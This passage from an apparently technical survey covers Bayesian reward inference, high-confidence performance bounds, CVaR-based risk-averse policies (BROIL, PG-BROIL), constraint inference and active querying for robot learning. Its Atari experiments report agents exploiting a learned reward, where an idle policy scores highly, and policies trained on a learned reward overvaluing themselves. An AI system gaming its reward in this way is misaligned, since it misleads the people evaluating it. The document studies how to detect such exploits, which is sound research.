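The same works for a whole policy, using its average feature totals over many runs. These averages depend on how the policy behaves and not on the weights, so one batch of runs is enough to evaluate the policy under every sampled reward. For Bayesian REX, which infers weights from ranked recordings, Brown and colleagues turned this into a high-confidence performance bound:

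1. Run the policy 100 times and average the feature totals.
2. Multiply the averages by each sampled weight vector.
3. Sort the results and take the 5th percentile.

If the model is right, the policy's true expected reward is above this bound with 95% posterior probability. Bayesian REX fixes the length of the weight vector, so the bound is useful for comparing policies but isn't in game points.

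### Did the bounds expose exploits?

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on Atari games with four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. They also tested a policy that never acts. In some games this policy survives until the emulator stops, after up to about 100,000 steps, so a learned reward that is slightly positive at each step adds up to a high total.

| Game | Policy | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
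|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 339 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The idle policy has a higher mean than A or D in all three games. The bound clearly shows that the idle policy is poor in Beam Rider, but shows this only partly in Breakout, where the idle policy still ranks above A. In Seaquest, the bound doesn't show it at all.

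Dividing by the length of the game gives per-step rewards that explain the difference. In Beam Rider, idling has a mean reward of 0.001 per step and a 5th percentile of −0.016, so it is uncertain under the posterior whether idling is good, and summing over 100,000 steps magnifies that uncertainty. In Seaquest, the 5th percentile is +0.008 per step, so at least 95% of the sampled weights reward idling. The prior may have contributed, because the sampler rejected any weights that gave the worst recording a negative total, and weights that reward every step easily pass that test.

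Adding one ranked recording of idle play corrected the Seaquest result, lowering the idle policy's mean to −322. The opposite problem arose in Breakout, where the agent trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points but had a bound of −370, probably because none of the original recordings showed a score above 32. Brown and colleagues added a recording of this agent, ranked best, and one of idle play, ranked worst, which raised the agent's bound to 289. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or only that it is unfamiliar, and someone has to watch the policy to find out which.

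The bounds can also favour policies trained on the learned reward. In a comparison over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained with Bayesian REX had a bound of 38.1 and scored 649, while an agent trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and scored 2,135. Training on a learned reward tends to find behaviour whose learned reward is too high, and the bound is computed from the same posterior.

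Other ways of estimating uncertainty had different weaknesses. An ensemble of five reward networks placed the idle policy below policies A to D in all five games tested, but in Beam Rider and Breakout its bound for D, the best of the four, was lower than its bound for A. Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, failed to place the idle policy below all four in three games.

### Expected reward, quantiles and the worst cases

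A robot can also use the distribution to choose a policy. The simplest rule maximises expected reward by planning with the posterior mean. A more cautious rule maximises a low quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR). Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the cases at or below that quantile. Their method, BROIL, maximises a mixture:

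λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1, risk is ignored, and with λ = 0, only the worst cases count. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the shortcut, with the worst tenth of the posterior as the tail.

| Rule | Value of the shortcut | Gain at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| MAP penalty | +5 | 10 |
| 10% quantile | −5 | 20 |
| Expected reward | −7 | 22 |
| BROIL, λ = 0.5 | −46 | 61 |
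| CVaR | −85 | 100 |

The quantile turns out to be less cautious than the plain average. Exactly a tenth of the probability lies below −5, and the quantile ignores how bad those cases are, so it would stay at −5 if the largest penalty were 1,000 instead of 100. Moving from the 10% to the 9% quantile would drop the value straight to −85. CVaR takes the size of the tail into account, and it is also easier to optimise. With a finite set of posterior samples, it equals

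max over σ of [σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α)]

where X is the policy's reward, (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of σ, and 1 − α is the share of cases in the tail. For the shortcut, α = 0.9 and σ = −5 give −5 − (0.1 × 80)/0.1 = −85. BROIL puts this formula into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently, whereas finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard.

This risk comes from uncertainty about a fixed penalty, so repeating an action doesn't average it out. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) instead applies CVaR to a known quantity, such as a robot's speed, that varies as the robot moves. Suppose the robot crosses the orange region 100 times. If the harm varied independently between crossings, with the probabilities above, the total would usually be a loss of between 200 and 1,200. But if the penalty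 is fixed but unknown, the total is a gain of 500, a loss of 500 or a loss of 8,500.

### Cautious policies in experiments

In one BROIL experiment, a single demonstration avoided red cells on a small grid but gave little information about how bad they were. From another part of the grid, the shortest route to the exit crossed red cells. A policy trained on the posterior mean took that route.

Surprisingly, the policy that maximised CVaR alone also entered red cells. The reward for white cells was unknown too, and in the worst cases a long walk over white cells was about as bad as a short one through red. A second version of BROIL measures reward relative to the demonstrator, who never entered a red cell, and its policy with λ = 0 avoided red completely. This problem doesn't arise when the nominal reward is known, as in most constraint inference, because the reward for the long route is then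 certain.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics. Its method, PG-BROIL, scores each batch of runs under every sampled reward and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. With λ = 0.5 and a tail of one tenth, those rewards get eleven times the weight of the others.

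They first gave a point-mass robot a map with a region of uncertain value. Entering the region was worth 5 units on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With a high λ the robot drove straight through, and with a low λ it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided the region. Training became unstable at λ = 0, and the resulting policy had worse expected reward and CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

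Two further experiments used Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from a few comparisons. In the first, a robot had three comparisons and had to collect trash without entering a grey border. In the second, a robot arm had five comparisons, none of which showed it entering an uncertain region that later lay near its target.

| Measure | Bayesian REX, posterior mean | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
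| Steps in the grey border, out of 100 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm's steps in the uncertain region, out of 200 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Arm's steps at the target, out of 200 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

The arm experiment resembles the earlier case of a constraint with no data. The sampled weights for the region ranged from −1 to +1, and their mean happened to be positive, so an agent that maximised expected reward entered it. CVaR kept the arm out without any assumption that the region carried a penalty. It would also keep a robot out of harmless unfamiliar regions. That is a bigger drawback for a vacuum cleaner facing a new floor pattern than for a car facing an unknown object on the road.

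The trash results are for the best value of λ, which Javed and colleagues could identify because they knew the true task. A designer with only the comparisons would have to choose λ without knowing the true task. The arm results come from three training runs and vary widely, with a standard deviation of 35 steps for Bayesian REX in the uncertain region.

### Constraints with a chosen level of confidence

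*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies a quantile to the constraint itself. Like the variational method described earlier, it represents uncertainty about feasibility with a Beta distribution. The mean of that distribution may give a looser constraint than the true one, so the method uses a low quantile instead. For 90% confidence, it takes the value that the true feasibility exceeds with probability 0.9.

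The two parameters of the Beta distribution work like counts of evidence for and against feasibility. With four units of evidence that a trajectory is acceptable and none against, the mean feasibility is 0.83 and the 90%-confidence value is 0.63. With 19 units in favour, these values rise to 0.95 and 0.89. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint, even at the same required confidence.

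The designer can use this to test whether there are enough demonstrations. They set a confidence level and a target for the task reward, then train a policy under the inferred constraint. If the policy misses the target, they collect more demonstrations and try again. In a simulated walking task with 80% confidence, rewards rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300. However, if the true constraint makes the target unreachable, the designer will keep collecting demonstrations that can't help.

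With the confidence level set to 70%, the violation rate during training fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. With 150 demonstrations of the walking task, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. A violation rate below 30% was taken as evidence that the 70% confidence level is correct, but the confidence level is the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, which the violation rate doesn't measure. A constraint that is too loose might lead to a violation in every run or in none. A direct test would infer constraints from many separate sets of demonstrations and count how often they were strict enough.

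Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the stopping rule on the regret of the robot's whole policy. They calculate it under each sampled reward and stop when a high quantile of the results falls below a threshold. They express regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one, so a user can set the threshold as a percentage.

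In the shortcut example, crossing has a regret of 0, 5 or 85, depending on the penalty, and the clean route has a regret of 5 or 0. If a regret of 5 is acceptable, a robot on the clean route needs no more data, even though the penalty could still be 10 or 100. Trinh and colleagues evaluate the best policy under the MAP reward, which here is the shortcut, so their rule would require more demonstrations at any confidence level above 90%.

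The bounds also account for the limited number of samples. With 100 independent samples, the 95th smallest regret estimates the 95% quantile but may well be too low. Being 95% confident of not underestimating the quantile requires using the 99th smallest. In tests on 5-by-5 grids with four features, the bounds were correct in almost all cases and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The simulated expert showed the best action in randomly chosen states, which gives more varied evidence than a person who always starts from the same place.

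### Choosing the next question

If the data aren't sufficient, the robot can choose what to ask. One approach picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and another picks the one that most improves the robot's decisions. They can disagree. Suppose the penalties have the same probabilities as before, but the shortcut now gains 50. The robot can ask one of two questions, and the person answers reliably:

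- **Is a violation worse than losing 15 units?** This separates a penalty of 10 from the other two and provides 0.97 bits of information. If the answer is yes, the mean penalty rises to 40, which is still below 50, so the robot takes the shortcut whatever the answer.
- **Is a violation worse than losing 50 units?** This provides only 0.47 bits, but it identifies the penalty of 100. One time in ten, the answer saves the robot from losing 50, so the question is worth 5 units on average.

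*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes the second approach for demonstrations. Its algorithm, ActiveVaR, computes a high quantile of the current policy's regret from each possible starting state, then queries the person for the right action in the state where this quantile is highest. It stops when no state's quantile exceeds a threshold. In one grid example, every route from the right-hand edge crossed a blue cell. A method based on uncertainty about actions made two queries next to blue cells, while ActiveVaR made its second query on a yellow cell that the robot could avoid.

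ActiveVaR can also show the person a trajectory and ask which parts are good or bad. On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, it learned less from each trajectory than a method that maximised information about the reward. But it took 0.01 seconds to choose a question, while the other method took more than 14 minutes.

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the robot may also need to explore, because it doesn't know where its actions lead. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that errors in the inferred costs come from errors in the estimated dynamics and in the estimated expert policy. Their exploration strategies collect data where these errors matter most. However, their goal is to recover every cost function that explains the expert's behavior. For a hard constraint, a forbidden action can have any positive cost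 up to an assumed maximum in that set, so even perfect exploration can't determine how severe a violation is.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose where each demonstration should start and end. They represent the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, which provides a best estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Each round has four steps:

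1. Find the points where existing demonstrations press against the constraint, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
2. Draw several plausible boundaries from the fitted process.
3. Find the most uncertain point on each boundary.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted path should touch the boundary near that point, and request a demonstration.

They compared this with choosing starts and goals at random and measured the share of sampled points each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

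| Task | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

In the wheeled-robot tasks, the extra errors from random queries were mostly near the boundary. The method also located an obstacle more accurately on a physical robot arm. It assumes that demonstrators take locally optimal paths and never cross the boundary, so it finds where a constraint lies but not how severe it is. To measure severity in a similar way, a researcher could choose starts and goals for which the detour lowers the reward by about as much as the current estimate of the penalty. Whether the person takes the detour or crosses the boundary would then be hard to predict, so observing the choice would provide more information.

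### Errors in the posterior

The cautious rules depend most on the tail of the posterior, where the data often have the least influence. In the earlier example of 100 unanimous answers, the average penalty in the worst tenth of the posterior is about 23 if the prior has a standard deviation of 10, and about 210 if it has a standard deviation of 100. If a violation gains 50 units, a robot that maximises CVaR would commit it under the first prior but avoid it under the second, although the person gave the same answers.

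A wrong likelihood can also hide the risk. Suppose the probabilities in the shortcut example came from equal priors and a correct likelihood. If the method counted overlapping comparisons as independent, tripling the log-likelihood, the probabilities of the three penalties would be 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The mean penalty would fall from 22 to 11.5, so a robot that maximises expected reward would take the shortcut. CVaR for the worst tenth would rise from −85 to about −8.

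The BROIL paper states that the method does not guarantee safety. If the shortcut also crosses the path of delivery trolleys, and no feature records them, every sampled reward omits that danger and CVaR is still −85. Asking for more comparisons between recordings without trolleys would make the robot more confident without correcting the error. A designer can protect against some of these mistakes by repeating the CVaR calculation for each version of the model in the earlier sensitivity checks and choosing a policy acceptable under all of them.
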